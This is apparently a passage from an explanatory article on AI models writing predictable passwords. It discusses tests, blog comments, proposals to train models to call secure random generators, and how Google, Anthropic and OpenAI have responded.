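*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) takes a different approach to biased coin flips. Software outside the model flips a fair coin, and the model decides whether to accept each result. To get heads 75% of the time, the model should accept every head but only one tail in three. Most of the randomness comes from outside, but the model still has to choose which tails to accept. For passwords, it would be simpler for the outside software to choose all the characters and the model to copy them.

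In the comments on security expert Bruce Schneier's 2026 blog post, *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords*, Rob Russell describes asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 for passwords. None repeated, but the first 50 all began with a capital letter. When Russell complained, Claude produced a second batch that looked more random, then wrote a short program that used Python's secure random generator. Russell judged the second batch from letter counts that Claude had charted, so those passwords may still have been easy to guess. Running the program would avoid that problem.

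### Teaching models to call a generator

Irregular asks AI companies to train their models, and direct their coding agents, to use secure password generation by default. Lahav said much the same to Manthorpe, comparing this to a person using a calculator. Patrick Gill, another commenter on Schneier's post, points out that language models used to be bad at arithmetic too, and expects this problem to be as fixable.

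The comparison is good because the model only has to recognise when to use the tool, without getting better at the task itself. Companies can also check this automatically, because a log shows whether the model called the generator. They can reward the call in training and count how often the model skips it.

Matthias Urlichs, also in the comments, suggests replacing password-like strings in the training data with calls to a tool. This would remove many of the examples that models imitate. Nobody appears to have published a test of the idea.

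Claude Code's switch to secure commands between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is a sign of progress, but the newer model still wrote passwords itself when asked to "suggest" one. A convincing test would cover many wordings, as well as larger jobs in which the user never mentions a password. Even if a model called a generator in all 300 of 300 varied tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%.

The model also has to use the right random number generator. One commenter reports that a model used both `openssl rand` and `rand()`. In many programming languages, `rand()` is meant for uses such as games and simulations, and an attacker may be able to predict its output.

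Some models have no password generator to call. A model accessed through an API can run a command only if the developer has connected it to software that executes commands. Without that connection, the safest reply is to recommend a password manager instead of writing a password.

### Gemini's warning

Gemini 3 Pro gave Irregular a warning close to that reply. Following it would have protected users from password guessing, but its stated reason, that the password had been "processed through servers", could lead them to the wrong solution. Someone worried only about servers might run an open model on their own computer and trust its passwords, but GitGuardian's results for Qwen, Llama and Gemma show that those can be predictable too.

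A more accurate warning would say that the model tends to give many people similar passwords, but it would do little for someone who uses a coding agent and never reads its output. Google's models were also inconsistent about warning users, since Gemini 3 Flash gave no warning in Irregular's tests.

### Company responses and newer models

Google and Anthropic declined to comment to Sky News. Manthorpe says Sky also contacted OpenAI but doesn't report an answer. As of early December 2026, none of the three companies appears to have commented publicly on the findings since then or announced a product change that addresses them. They may have changed their training or hidden instructions without saying so.

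There also appear to be no published password tests of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, so the February results may not describe the models people use now. GitGuardian's later test also predates these three. In that test, the GPT-5 family's passwords never repeated but still followed patterns, so a lack of repeats from a newer model wouldn't show that the problem was gone.

GPT-5.4 still did badly in the number-picking studies in June, which gives some reason to expect that models still write predictable passwords when they don't use a tool. The studies don't show how often a current chatbot or agent calls a generator instead. To find out, researchers would have to send many differently worded requests to both the consumer apps and the programming interfaces, each in a new conversation, and record how the model made every password.
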